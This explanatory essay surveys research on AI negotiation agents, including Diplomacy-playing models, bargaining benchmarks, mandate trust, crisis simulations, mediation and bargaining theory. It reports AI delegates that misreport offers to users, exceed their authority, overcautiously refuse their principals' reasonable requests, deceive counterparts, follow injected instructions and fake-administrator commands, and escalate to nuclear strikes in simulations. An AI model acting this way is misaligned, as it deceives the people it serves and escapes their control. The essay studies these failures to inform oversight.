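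In 2022, Meta's CICERO reached human-level play in the board game Diplomacy by combining a small language model with separate planning software. Meta called it largely honest because the developers designed it to base its messages on the moves it was planning. Critics, including the MIT researcher Peter Park, pointed to a game in which CICERO, playing France, arranged with Germany to move into the North Sea and then promised to defend England there. Part of the dispute is over whether a promise is dishonest if it matches CICERO's plan when sent but becomes false two turns later because the plan has changed. Such changes could explain many of CICERO's betrayals, but not a promise of protection made after it had arranged the attack.

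CICERO may not have been an especially good negotiator. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis in which Wongkamjan and others concluded that CICERO succeeded mainly through better strategy, not better communication.

CICERO had trained on games between people. Duffy and colleagues wanted to test general models without special training, so they wrote software that describes the board in text and lists the legal moves. In their main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model. Larger models generally scored higher, but even with the list of legal moves, between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders were invalid.

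The two best models were OpenAI's o3 and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their scores were too close to separate when players could negotiate, but o3 was clearly ahead when the researchers banned messages. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it less likely to take their territory. If so, negotiating reduced its lead.

In another experiment, a model played Turkey when every other power considered it an enemy, and had one negotiation phase to improve relations. Lying and apologising worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator's command telling the other players to obey succeeded about as often as the best of these and improved relations more than twice as much. The same kind of attack worked well for Inject+Voss. The target model was always Mistral-Small, so the results mostly show what works on one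 small model.

Instructions mattered about as much as they had in the MIT competition. Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games as France under the basic instructions and 9 of 10 after the researchers rewrote them to demand constant attack. Comparing two models would therefore require knowing how much work went into the instructions for each. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), based on an attempt to reproduce an earlier negotiation benchmark, similarly warns that results can depend on the choice of model and how researchers configure the test.

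### What the tests leave out

None of these agents needs a legislature to approve its deals. In TradeWar, for example, each country has economic targets, but no parliament or coalition partner can reject what its negotiator signs. The agents therefore get no practice at judging which deals each side could get approved at home (its "win-set"), or at pointing to a sceptical parliament to win concessions.

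The tests also leave little room for useful ambiguity. TradeWar discards any term that its software cannot turn into a number and a direction, so wording like the Security Council's in 1967 would have no effect. In the supply-chain and car experiments, the researchers can score a contract only if it specifies every term.

Tests of AI negotiation mostly lack real stakes. In Project Deal, Claude agents traded the actual belongings of Anthropic employees, but a bad deal on a second-hand bicycle has only minor consequences. An AI delegate has nothing to lose in either a test or a real negotiation, but in a real one its principal may panic, change the mandate halfway through or refuse to pay, and the delegate then has to cope.

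Relationships in these tests are short. In the MIT competition, each negotiation stood alone, so an agent could not carry a bad reputation into the next one. TradeWar and Diplomacy last longer, but they end on a known date, and players don't expect to negotiate with each other about something else ten years later, as foreign ministers might.

Developers have since released stronger models than any of those tested.

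| Test | Strongest or best-known models |
|---|---|
| MIT competition | GPT-4o-mini |
| Supply-chain contracts | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max |
| Car sales | Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Freight tournament | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek-R1 70B |
| Diplomacy | o3, Kimi K2, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 |

The findings on basic errors are probably the most outdated, since newer models should sign fewer loss-making contracts and make fewer illegal moves. It is harder to guess whether current models still give away concessions to a buyer whose priorities they understand, because Qwen3-235B understood those priorities and still bargained badly. A company could cheaply repeat the car experiment with a newer model before authorizing it to negotiate.

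## What must be true before an AI can be trusted with a mandate?

An AI delegate can bargain well and still represent its principal badly. It might win a concession its principal doesn't care about, reveal the principal's limit, or sign a deal without permission. A principal therefore needs evidence on seven points besides bargaining skill.

| The delegate must | Otherwise | A good test |
|---|---|---|
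| Learn what the principal wants | It wins the wrong concessions | Have it and the principal rank the same possible deals separately |
| Keep the reservation point secret | The other side offers the worst acceptable terms | Search its messages for secrets from its instructions |
| Resist manipulation | The other side controls both ends of the deal | Pay people to trick it |
| Stay within its authority | It signs what the principal forbade | Change its limits halfway and see what it signs |
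| Know when to refer back | It guesses, or asks about everything | Mix cases where it should ask with cases where it shouldn't |
| Behave consistently under pressure | Its behaviour in calm tests is a poor guide to a crisis | Repeat the same talks, with and without a deadline |
| Keep a record that people can check | Nobody discovers the other failures | Compare its reports with the full transcript |

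### A faulty mandate

In the earlier example, State A values a tariff cut at 7 and a quota at 3, and State B values them the other way round. Suppose the official who writes A's mandate enters the two numbers in the wrong order. A's delegate then ranks the quota above the tariff cut, so it demands the quota and offers the tariff cut in exchange. B wants the quota too, but A's delegate keeps insisting, and B settles for the tariff cut because 3 is better than nothing.

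The delegate reports a gain of 7, but A and B have each actually gained 3, which makes this the worst of the four deals in the earlier table. The delegate's bargaining skill made the outcome worse. A weaker negotiator with the same mandate would have let B keep the quota and reported a gain of 3, when A had actually gained 7.

| What A gets | Delegate's score | True value to A |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff cut only | 3 | 7 |
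| Quota only | 7 | 3 |
| Half of each | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

No score based on the delegate's own weights can reveal this error. A delegate with the right weights that won the tariff cut would also report 7. Comparing the result with other possible deals doesn't help, because the delegate would score those deals with the same wrong weights. More practice would only make the delegate better at winning the quota.

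Somebody has to compare the weights with what A's ministers want. Before the talks, an official could show a minister and the delegate the same two deals and check that they prefer the same one. Asking whether A would rather have only the tariff cut or only the quota would expose the mistake. A choice between "half of each" and "both" would miss it, because each of those deals gets the same score under the right and wrong weights.

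AI delegates may often get the order of two priorities wrong. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their taste in books, and sent an agent to trade on their behalf. The employees also ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat. The agents traded well with what they knew, but Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented.

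People's past choices may be a better guide to what they want than a written description. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), about three-quarters of participants conveyed their preferences to an AI system at least as well through their choices as through a written statement. Those who delegated to the system they had instructed in words expected it to do better, but on average it did not. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) warns that people may also trust an agent too much because they helped to design it. A minister who spent a day working on the mandate may therefore be a poor judge of whether it worked. An AI system could infer a government's preferences from past votes and treaties, though a newly elected government may want something else.

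### Keeping secrets

Liu (2026) tested several of the requirements together in *Faithful Delegates?*. Seventeen language models negotiated refunds, bills and second-hand sales for a simulated principal, whose mandate set two thresholds. Under such a mandate, the buyer's delegate in the machine example could accept any price up to 80, would have to ask before accepting one between 80 and 100, and could never go above 100. The models also knew private facts and held documents, some of which they needed permission to share.

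A negotiation counted as a success only if the delegate reached the right outcome, which was sometimes no deal, without breaking the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing a secret. The 17 models' success rates ranged from 6 to 75 percent. A simple program with fixed rules succeeded in 92 percent of negotiations, though Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios worked. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48 percent involved at least one breach, so a signed deal is poor evidence that a delegate did its job. All the models were fairly small ones that anyone can download, and the leading commercial models might do much better.

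The models were better at respecting the principal's limit than at hiding it. They agreed to something worse than the limit in 1 to 26 percent of negotiations, but revealed the limit in 2 to 80 percent. In one case, an internet provider offered a customer's delegate a $140 credit. The delegate asked for $165 but added that its client would complain to the regulators if they could not agree on at least $145, and the provider then offered exactly $145.

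This sort of leak can greatly reduce a negotiator's gain. The rule-following program normally won 70 percent of the available gain, but it won nothing when Liu added one sentence stating its limit. This is the worst case, because the scripted counterpart always offered exactly that limit once it received the information. Many AI negotiators fail to exploit such information, and a human supplier might not notice it.

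Telling a delegate to keep a secret helps only a little. *MAGPIE* (2025) reports that naming the private items and threatening penalties for disclosing them reduced leaks by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the failures that *Loyal Agents* (2026) examines, the agent volunteered a fact to support a legitimate request. The $145 limit leaked in much the same way, as part of a threat.

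Stronger instructions can also make a delegate much less useful. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) gave 13 models private briefings and had counterparts probe for the contents. Nine models failed in at most about a fifth of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing reasonable requests from their own principals, such as summarising the principal's notes. Both of the remedies Li and Shi tried, a set of loyalty rules and extra training, reduced one kind of failure but increased the other. When Liu gave one model those loyalty rules, it committed fewer breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59 to 26 percent.

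A principal can limit the damage by telling the delegate less. If the buyer of the machine gives its delegate a limit of 85 and requires it to ask before offering more, the delegate cannot reveal that the buyer would pay 100, but the buyer has to answer more questions.

### Tricks and limits

Liu tested every situation under seven tactics, including plain cooperation, to see which did the most harm. Instructions hidden in the counterpart's message did the most, lowering the success rate by 12 percentage points. The models followed these instructions, the same kind of attack that worked in the MIT competition, in 5 to 57 percent of cases. Ordinary hard bargaining was almost as effective. Refusing to budge lowered the success rate by 9 points and extreme opening offers lowered it by 7, while false deadlines and invented rules made almost no difference. When a company's representative falsely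 said that nobody more senior could hear an appeal, the models tried to appeal anyway only 56 percent of the time.

Scripted tests only include tricks that the researcher has thought of, and people improvise. Wall Street Journal journalists talked an AI agent that ran a small shop in their newsroom into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The journalists had little to gain. A supplier with a million-dollar contract at stake would have more reason to keep trying.

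Limits on authority are easier to enforce, because ordinary software can do it. Liu's models exceeded their authority in 2 to 23 percent of negotiations, by accepting an offer or sharing a document without asking first. They also missed changes. In some situations the principal tightened the limit on the third turn, and 13 percent of the agreements that followed satisfied only the old limit. For one model, Liu added a program that blocked any binding step outside the mandate, and this stopped nearly all the unauthorised agreements. It did nothing about leaks, because it did not read the messages. (Whether a deal that exceeds the mandate still binds the principal is a legal question.)

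Knowing when to refer back takes more judgment. If a question costs $20 of a manager's time and a wrong deal would cost $400, the delegate should ask whenever it has more than a 5 percent chance of being wrong. This rule works only if the delegate can estimate its own chance of error, and the model in Nay's lobbying test was badly overconfident. Fixed thresholds like Liu's avoid the problem for prices, but they can't cover a proposal nobody foresaw.

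### Crises and deadlines

A delegate that passes all these tests in routine talks might still behave differently when the stakes rise. Researchers have mostly studied this through simulated military crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented nations and found that most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. A few runs ended in nuclear war, though those models are now several generations old.

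Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tried the same idea with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Payne scored each action by how far it escalated the crisis, with all-out nuclear war at 1,000. GPT-5.2's typical peak score rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in those with deadlines. Twice, GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini just after Gemini had described GPT-5.2's habit of backing down. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still,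 treaty talks often finish in a rush, so tests without a deadline could miss the behaviour that matters most.

None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however small, even when they were losing. At most, they sometimes used less force. A diplomat who could never concede anything would be of little use in most negotiations.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models as advisers rather than as players. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and gave each version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers recommended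 threatening to use the weapons rather than using them.

The advice also depended on which country the models were advising. They recommended a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. In an earlier CSIS test, which Michigan Public describes, models gave more aggressive advice to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China. The two tests used different questions and models, so they may not conflict, but neither is enough to show a general bias for or against the West. Some differences could even reflect good advice, since states have different nuclear doctrines. For example, models often cited China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

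Inconsistency is the more worrying result for a delegate. When a model answered the same crisis question five times, all five answers matched only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Consistency isn't enough to justify trust, because Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of answers.

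Role-play may not predict what a model would do in real use. A model playing a leader in an invented crisis may be continuing a dramatic story, and Payne's games always had a winner. Jensen and colleagues say their multiple-choice questions do not approximate real use, and they have no answers from human experts for comparison. The format affected some results. GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate with arms control agreements about 70 percent of the time, but the only options were to cooperate or not. In a small rerun that let the models reject both options, they did so in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and each time they proposed cooperating on conditions, as most diplomats would.

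These simulations suggest that one trial reveals little about a model, and that changing the deadline or country can greatly affect the results. They can't show how often a real adviser would recommend a nuclear threat. A foreign ministry would learn more by running its own system, with its own documents and instructions, through the same negotiation many times.

### Reports to the principal

A principal usually learns about a negotiation from the delegate, whose account may be wrong. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models. In some, a simulated user answered the agent's questions and had to consent to the deal. In others, the agent received the user's preferences at the start and worked alone.

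Agents that reported to a user misreported something in about 13 percent of negotiations. One agent told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. In another negotiation, the agent said it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and blamed "the system". Claude Haiku 4.5 misled its user in some way in half of its negotiations, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6 percent, though the judge was another GPT-5.6 model and may have rated a related model more leniently.

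Misconduct had almost no correlation with how good the deal was, so a principal can't infer from a good price that the report was honest. The channel itself has to save every message and offer automatically, where the delegate cannot edit them, so that someone can check the delegate's summary against the record. Deliberate deception by an AI system with its own aims would be a harder problem, but this experiment doesn't show any.

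### Should a delegate bluff?

Human negotiators commonly bluff about the worst terms they would accept, and many people regard this as a normal part of negotiating. Developers generally train language models to be honest, so the two norms conflict when a model negotiates for someone.

AI models have misled each other in bargaining tests. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain over cheap groceries with copies of themselves. In some tests, one side knew both reservation prices and the other knew only a likely range. Another model rated the informed side's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness, with 2 for withholding information without lying. The average ratings were between 1.0 and 1.3, which suggests misleading claims more than outright lies.

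The informed side did not benefit from its extra information. When a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller knew both prices, it got 29 percent of the available gain, and the uninformed buyer got 70 percent. Uninformed agents tended to open with more extreme offers because they did not know how unreasonable those offers were, while informed agents conceded more.

Better bargainers may also be less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximise its profit, without rewarding it for lying. Its deals improved, but its honesty fell by up to 0.72 points on the same scale. In one version, the trained seller's average price was more than the buyer could afford. Companies that train their own delegates to maximise profit could unintentionally make them less honest too.

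Suppose only one side's delegate refuses to bluff. As in the machine example, a seller who falsely claims a minimum of 70 can then raise the price from 80 to 85. If the buyer also bluffs and claims a maximum of 90, the price returns to 80. But mutual bluffing is risky. If the seller claims a minimum of 85 and the buyer claims a maximum of 75, no deal appears possible, and each misses out on a gain of 20.

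An honest delegate can decline to reveal its limit, but it has to decline every time it is asked. If the seller asks whether the limit is below 90, and the delegate answers only when the truth would help it, the seller can infer from its silence that the limit is 90 or higher.

A reputation for honesty also has advantages. When the buyer's delegate says it has a cheaper offer elsewhere, the seller will believe it, whereas a known bluffer might have to walk away to prove it. This only works if the seller can tell that the delegate is honest and that its information is true. A principal could give an honest delegate a false limit, and the delegate would sincerely pass it on.

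An AI negotiator should at least let its principal decide whether to bluff. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, agents acting for a user presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17 percent of negotiations, compared with 3 percent for agents without a user. One user called a target "not a hard minimum" and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the target was "non-negotiable". This tactic barely improved results, and in a treaty negotiation it could publicly commit a government to a demand the government never made.

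### How much should people approve?

A person can approve every offer an AI delegate makes, approve only the final text, or check a sample of deals afterwards. Suppose a retailer's delegate makes five offers to each of 2,000 suppliers. Reading an offer or a final contract takes two minutes, and auditing a full negotiation takes 20 minutes.

| Form of approval | Staff time | What it can catch | What it can miss |
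|---|---|---|---|
| Every offer | 333 hours | Bad offers, before the other side sees them | Anything that a bored reviewer skims over |
| Final text | 67 hours | Forbidden terms and wrong priorities | Leaks, and better deals that were available |
| Audit of 100 deals | 33 hours | Leaks, and patterns across many deals | Bad deals outside the sample |

Requiring a person to approve every offer gives the most control in theory, but it removes most of the speed. Two AI agents could exchange five offers in minutes. If each offer waits half a day for approval, the exchange takes two and a half days. The control may also weaken over time, since Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* says that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. Anthropic's coding agent can instead show the user a whole plan to edit and approve before it starts.

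Approving the final text takes much less effort, and it would expose the reversed weights in the faulty mandate, provided that the minister reads the terms and ignores the reported gain of 7. But it would not expose a leak. A buyer who sees a price of 99 for the machine can tell that it is within the limit of 100, but not that the delegate revealed the limit. Rejecting the text at this stage can also do harm, because the other side has already learned what the delegate was prepared to concede.

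An audit comes too late to stop a bad deal, but it is the only one of the three that covers many negotiations together. If most of a delegate's deals end exactly at its limit, the delegate is probably revealing that limit. Some low-stakes uses need even less oversight. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, people described what they wanted in an interview, and their agents then closed deals without them.

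It matters when people get involved, as well as how often. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, agents with an active user won 13.7 percent more than agents working alone. A user who took part only in the opening conversation got about half that gain, and one who just told the agent to go ahead got none. Agents also misled these passive users in about 9 percent of negotiations. The gain did not appear in the two games that depended most on finding trades across several issues, which are closest to treaty talks.

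For a treaty, it would make sense for ministers to approve the priorities before the talks and the text at the end, and for the delegate to ask before making any concession it can't withdraw. A retailer with thousands of small contracts could rely on software limits and audits, as long as the auditors use figures from outside the mandate. In the earlier example of the mistyped borrowing cost, an auditor who checked one deal against the company's accounts would have found the $170 loss.

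## Could AI make agreements possible that people cannot reach alone?

Two sides can have a bargaining range and still fail to reach a deal. Negotiating may take more time and money than the deal is worth, or each side may exaggerate so much that no deal seems possible. One side may not trust the other to keep its word. People also lose their tempers and overlook trades that would suit everyone. AI might help with all of these problems, but the evidence so far varies a lot.

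| Why deals fail | What AI might change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining costs too much | Cheap delegates bargain over small matters | In use for supply contracts, only imagined for noise or pollution |
| Each side hides its limit | A system reads both sides' secrets and reveals only a verdict | Theory |
| People miss good trades or get angry | AI mediators suggest terms and calm people down | Laboratory experiments |
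| One side cannot trust the other's promise | AI agents refuse orders that would break a treaty | A proposal |

### Deals too small to bother with

Suppose the owner of a delivery truck saves $3 by sending it down a quiet street at night, and each of the 20 households there would put up with the noise for 10 cents. The owner could pay them $2 in total and still be $1 ahead, but making a deal with 20 households isn't worth the effort for $1. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people would settle such conflicts privately if bargaining cost nothing.

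In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, thinks that AI agents could make bargaining almost effortless. He imagines everyone having an agent that negotiates based on their preferences. If a child with asthma lived on a street, the parents' agent would charge diesel trucks more to enter it, and each truck's agent would either pay or choose another route.

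Companies already use AI to negotiate small contracts cheaply, as Walmart does with its suppliers through a chatbot. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is "collapsing" the costs of finding people to deal with, negotiating with them and enforcing the result. Krier's street-level markets are still imaginary, though, and would be harder to run because one truck would need the consent of 20 households at once.

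Any household can hold out for more. If the other 19 accept 10 cents each, the truck's owner can afford up to $1.10 for the last one, so it might demand $1. If several households try this, the truck takes another route and they all get nothing. Krier suggests a bargaining club, in which each household privately enters its minimum and software offers the whole group one price per household. He says honesty would then be the best strategy. But somebody's minimum has to set the price. If the highest one does, and it is 10 cents, that household can enter 14 cents and still get a deal, because the owner can afford 15 cents each. Krier also proposes taxing people on the prices they claim. This would discourage exaggeration, but a household that honestly enters a high minimum because it dislikes noise would also pay more tax.

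Making bargaining easier does not settle who has to pay whom. If the households have a right to quiet, the truck's owner pays them. If the owner has a right to use the road, the households would have to offer him $3 to keep the truck away, but they won't because quiet is worth only $2 to them. The truck drives through in both cases, but the households are at least $2 better off in the first. Krier accepts that deciding who starts with which rights is a constitutional choice. He also accepts that wealth affects the result, since a poor farmer who needs cash may sell pollution rights cheaply. He relies on the state to enforce contracts and to stop people from doing things that no payment could make acceptable, such as releasing a pathogen.

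A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that effort can be useful because people who make it show what they really want. With AI, customising a job application takes almost no effort, so employers learn less from a customised one. Letters to government are losing credibility for the same reason.

### Private information

Making talks easier does not give anyone a reason to be honest. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that private information can block good deals under any bargaining procedure. Their theorem concerns a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an object, and either might value it more. If the two values are independent, trade is voluntary and no outsider contributes money, no procedure can ensure that they trade every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

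*Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (Schottmüller, 2023) uses the standard example, in which the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, say in millions of dollars. The buyer's value is higher half the time. If they traded in exactly those cases, the average gain over all cases would be 1/6. The best feasible procedure completes a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

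The average gain under that procedure depends on the gap between the two values, *g*. The density of a positive gap is 1 − *g*, so small gaps are more common than large ones. The average gain is the integral of *g*(1 − *g*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. Integrating from 0 instead gives 1/6, the ideal gain if every trade worth making took place. The best procedure therefore achieves about 84 percent of the possible gain, even though it misses 44 percent of the trades worth making, because those trades are the least valuable.

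Sealed offers can reach this figure. Each side writes down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. This gives the buyer a reason to offer less than the item is worth to them, and the seller a reason to ask for more. Where a trade is possible, a buyer with value *v* offers (2/3)*v* + 1/12 and a seller with value *c* asks for (2/3)*c* + 1/4, and neither can do better given what the other does. A buyer who values a building at $700,000 offers $550,000, while a seller who values it at $500,000 asks for about $583,000, so they don't trade and miss out on a combined gain of $200,000.

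A procedure could charge the buyer the seller's stated value and pay the seller the buyer's stated value, so that neither could improve its own price by lying. But for this building, the buyer would pay $500,000 and the seller would receive $700,000, and somebody else would have to supply the $200,000 difference. On average, the subsidy would equal the entire gain from trade.

AI delegates that exchange thousands of messages a second face the same limit, because the theorem depends on what each side can gain by lying. The agents in Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment almost always reached a deal, but both sides knew that some trade was worth making. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best procedure secures at least half of the possible gains when the two sides' values are independent, and that no procedure can guarantee a larger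 share in every case.

### A system that reads secrets

One way around the theorem is to stop the information from being private. An AI system could read both sides' confidential files, announce "deal at $600,000" or "no deal", and then delete everything it had read.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI agents could help an inventor and an investor reach a deal. An inventor has to reveal an idea to sell it, but an investor who has seen the idea can use it without paying. In the paper's design, each side sends an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The inventor's agent reveals the invention there, and the two agents bargain. If both accept, the system releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise it deletes the session. Suppose an invention would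 be worth $1 million with the investor's help and $400,000 without it. If the two sides split the extra $600,000 evenly, the inventor gets $700,000 and the investor gains $300,000.

According to *Conditional Recall* (2025), the hardware must keep data secret, prevent anyone from tampering with the code or data, and let outsiders verify which code is running. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that people do hack such systems. They suggest splitting the secret among several providers, so that a thief would need help from more than one, and using the method only for secrets worth less than the providers would risk by colluding. The agents also have to judge the invention correctly. A cap on the investor's budget and the inventor's right to reject a price would limit the damage from the agents' mistakes.

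Bargaining over a price is harder because the AI can check what each side would accept only if that information exists somewhere it can read. An agent can inspect an invention, but a government's willingness to give up a province may exist only in the president's head, and a president can write a misleading memo. The AI would need records that are hard to fake or leave out, such as audited accounts or signed offers from other buyers.

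Some principals would also refuse to take part. In the example with values between 0 and 1, suppose the AI reads both values and splits any gain evenly. A buyer with a value of 1 can then expect to gain 0.25, but could expect 0.28 from sealed offers, because the seller doesn't know how much the buyer would pay. By this calculation, every buyer with a value above about 0.85 does better by keeping that value secret. However, refusing an inspection might suggest to the seller that the buyer's value is high.

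When people don't know exactly how much they value something, telling them only roughly can help them reach a deal. Suppose an AI appraiser tells a buyer only whether an object is worth more than 1/3 to the buyer, and tells the seller only whether it is worth less than 2/3 to the seller. They trade at a price of 1/2 if both answers are yes. Schottmüller shows that this achieves 89 percent of the possible gain from trade, compared with 84 percent when both know their exact values, and that dividing the values into a few more categories raises the figure to 97.5 percent. The method works because people who know less about their own values have less to lie about. It would suit a sale of unexplored drilling rights better than a border dispute, where each government decided long ago what it wants.

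*Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) proves that a mediator who goes back and forth between the sides, helping each gradually discover how much it values what is being negotiated, can always make a fully efficient settlement possible.

### AI mediators

A mediator who has to rely on what the parties say is in a weaker position. In the model in Fey and Ramsay's *When is shuttle diplomacy worth the commute?* (2010), the parties' reasons to lie to the mediator cancel out any benefit of having one, so direct talks could produce every outcome that mediation can.

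But that model assumes perfectly rational negotiators, and real ones make mistakes. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* cites a review of 32 studies, which found that in one in five agreements the parties failed to agree on an issue even though they wanted the same outcome. A mediator can fix such mistakes without extracting any secrets.

The best-known early test of an AI mediator was about political opinions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, using a system called the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas. People in small groups privately wrote their views on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The members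 ranked the most promising drafts and criticised the winner in private, and the system then revised it.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and their groups ended up less divided. The human mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result is weak evidence about professionals. The human mediators' statements were also shorter, but people still agreed more with the system's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg replied in a letter to Science. According to the summary in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that people may have trusted the system because they misunderstood its designers' choices, such as how it ranked statements. Participants also gave up nothing by endorsing a statement about the voting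 age, so they had little reason to bluff.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports on 164 disputes in which a person played an online seller and an AI model played an angry customer who wanted a refund for a basketball jersey. In the scenario, each had already posted a bad review of the other.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
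| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. The AI mediator did reduce negative emotion in the sellers' messages, from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while human mediators had no significant effect. It also proposed a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for human mediators. It may have helped the two sides find larger joint gains when their priorities differed, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Both kinds of mediator could see each side's stated priorities, which people in a real dispute might hide or misreport.

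AI may also help parties prepare before they meet. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) reports that an AI system prepared people for a conflict between roommates about as well as professional mediators did, judging by participants' ratings shortly afterwards.

A mediator might get more honest answers once the parties have agreed on a price. A buyer with an urgent product launch will hide the deadline while negotiating the price, because the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is agreed, the buyer can admit the deadline and ask for a quick handover. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* used this idea in an experiment where pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. A language model then interviewed each person confidentially and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the first only if both accepted.

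Of 75 pairs, 65 accepted the proposal. The proposals changed the price in only two cases and mostly added terms that the pairs had overlooked, such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer. People who had this help rated their satisfaction with the final deal at an average of 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for people without it, though some of the difference may come from the extra attention. In an earlier study of software that suggested improvements after a deal, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. Pairs using that software had to negotiate again, whereas the language model wrote the new deal itself.

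The method might work less well on people who expect it. An experienced negotiator could hold back a concession in the first round to trade it in the second. Governments could try the method on a treaty they have signed but not yet ratified, though all of them would have to agree to every change.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and there should be some settlement that both sides prefer. His two main answers were that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, and that they sometimes cannot commit to keeping a deal. Because of the second problem, two states may go to war over something they could have divided, even if neither has any secrets.

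Suppose States A and B both claim territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Today each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 from a war, and both would prefer a deal that gives A 55 and B 45. But A's army is growing, and next year it will have a 90 percent chance of winning. A could then expect 80 from a war and would accept nothing less, which would leave B with 20 at most. A can promise today to accept 55, but B cannot enforce that promise next year. B therefore attacks now, while it can still expect 40.

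Better advice or faster talks would not help, because both governments already understand the problem. Krier recognises a domestic version of it, in which no outside court can make a ruler keep a deal with the public. He thinks public records of each bargain would make breaking one more politically damaging. Such records would probably restrain a mayor more than a dictator.

### Delegates that cannot give way

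In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can get better terms by sending a delegate whose instructions the delegate cannot change. In the machine example, the seller will accept as little as 60 and the buyer will pay up to 100. Suppose the buyer sends a delegate that can pay no more than 65, and the seller has no way to reach the buyer. The seller must choose between 65 and no sale, so it accepts 65 and gains 5, while the buyer gains 35.

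An AI delegate could make this tactic easier. A human delegate can usually phone the office for new instructions, but a company could publish its AI delegate's code and lock its instructions until the talks end. The seller would still have to believe that nobody can unlock the instructions.

The seller can do the same thing by sending a delegate that refuses anything below 95.

| | Seller's delegate is flexible | Seller's delegate is fixed at 95 |
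|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's delegate is flexible** | Each gains 20 | Buyer gains 5, seller gains 35 |
| **Buyer's delegate is fixed at 65** | Buyer gains 35, seller gains 5 | No deal |

If one side commits first and the other sees it, the other should give way. But talks fail if both commit at the same time. If neither knows what the other will do and both reason in the same way, game theory predicts that each will send a fixed delegate three-quarters of the time. Talks then fail 56 percent of the time, and each side gains 8.75 on average instead of 20.

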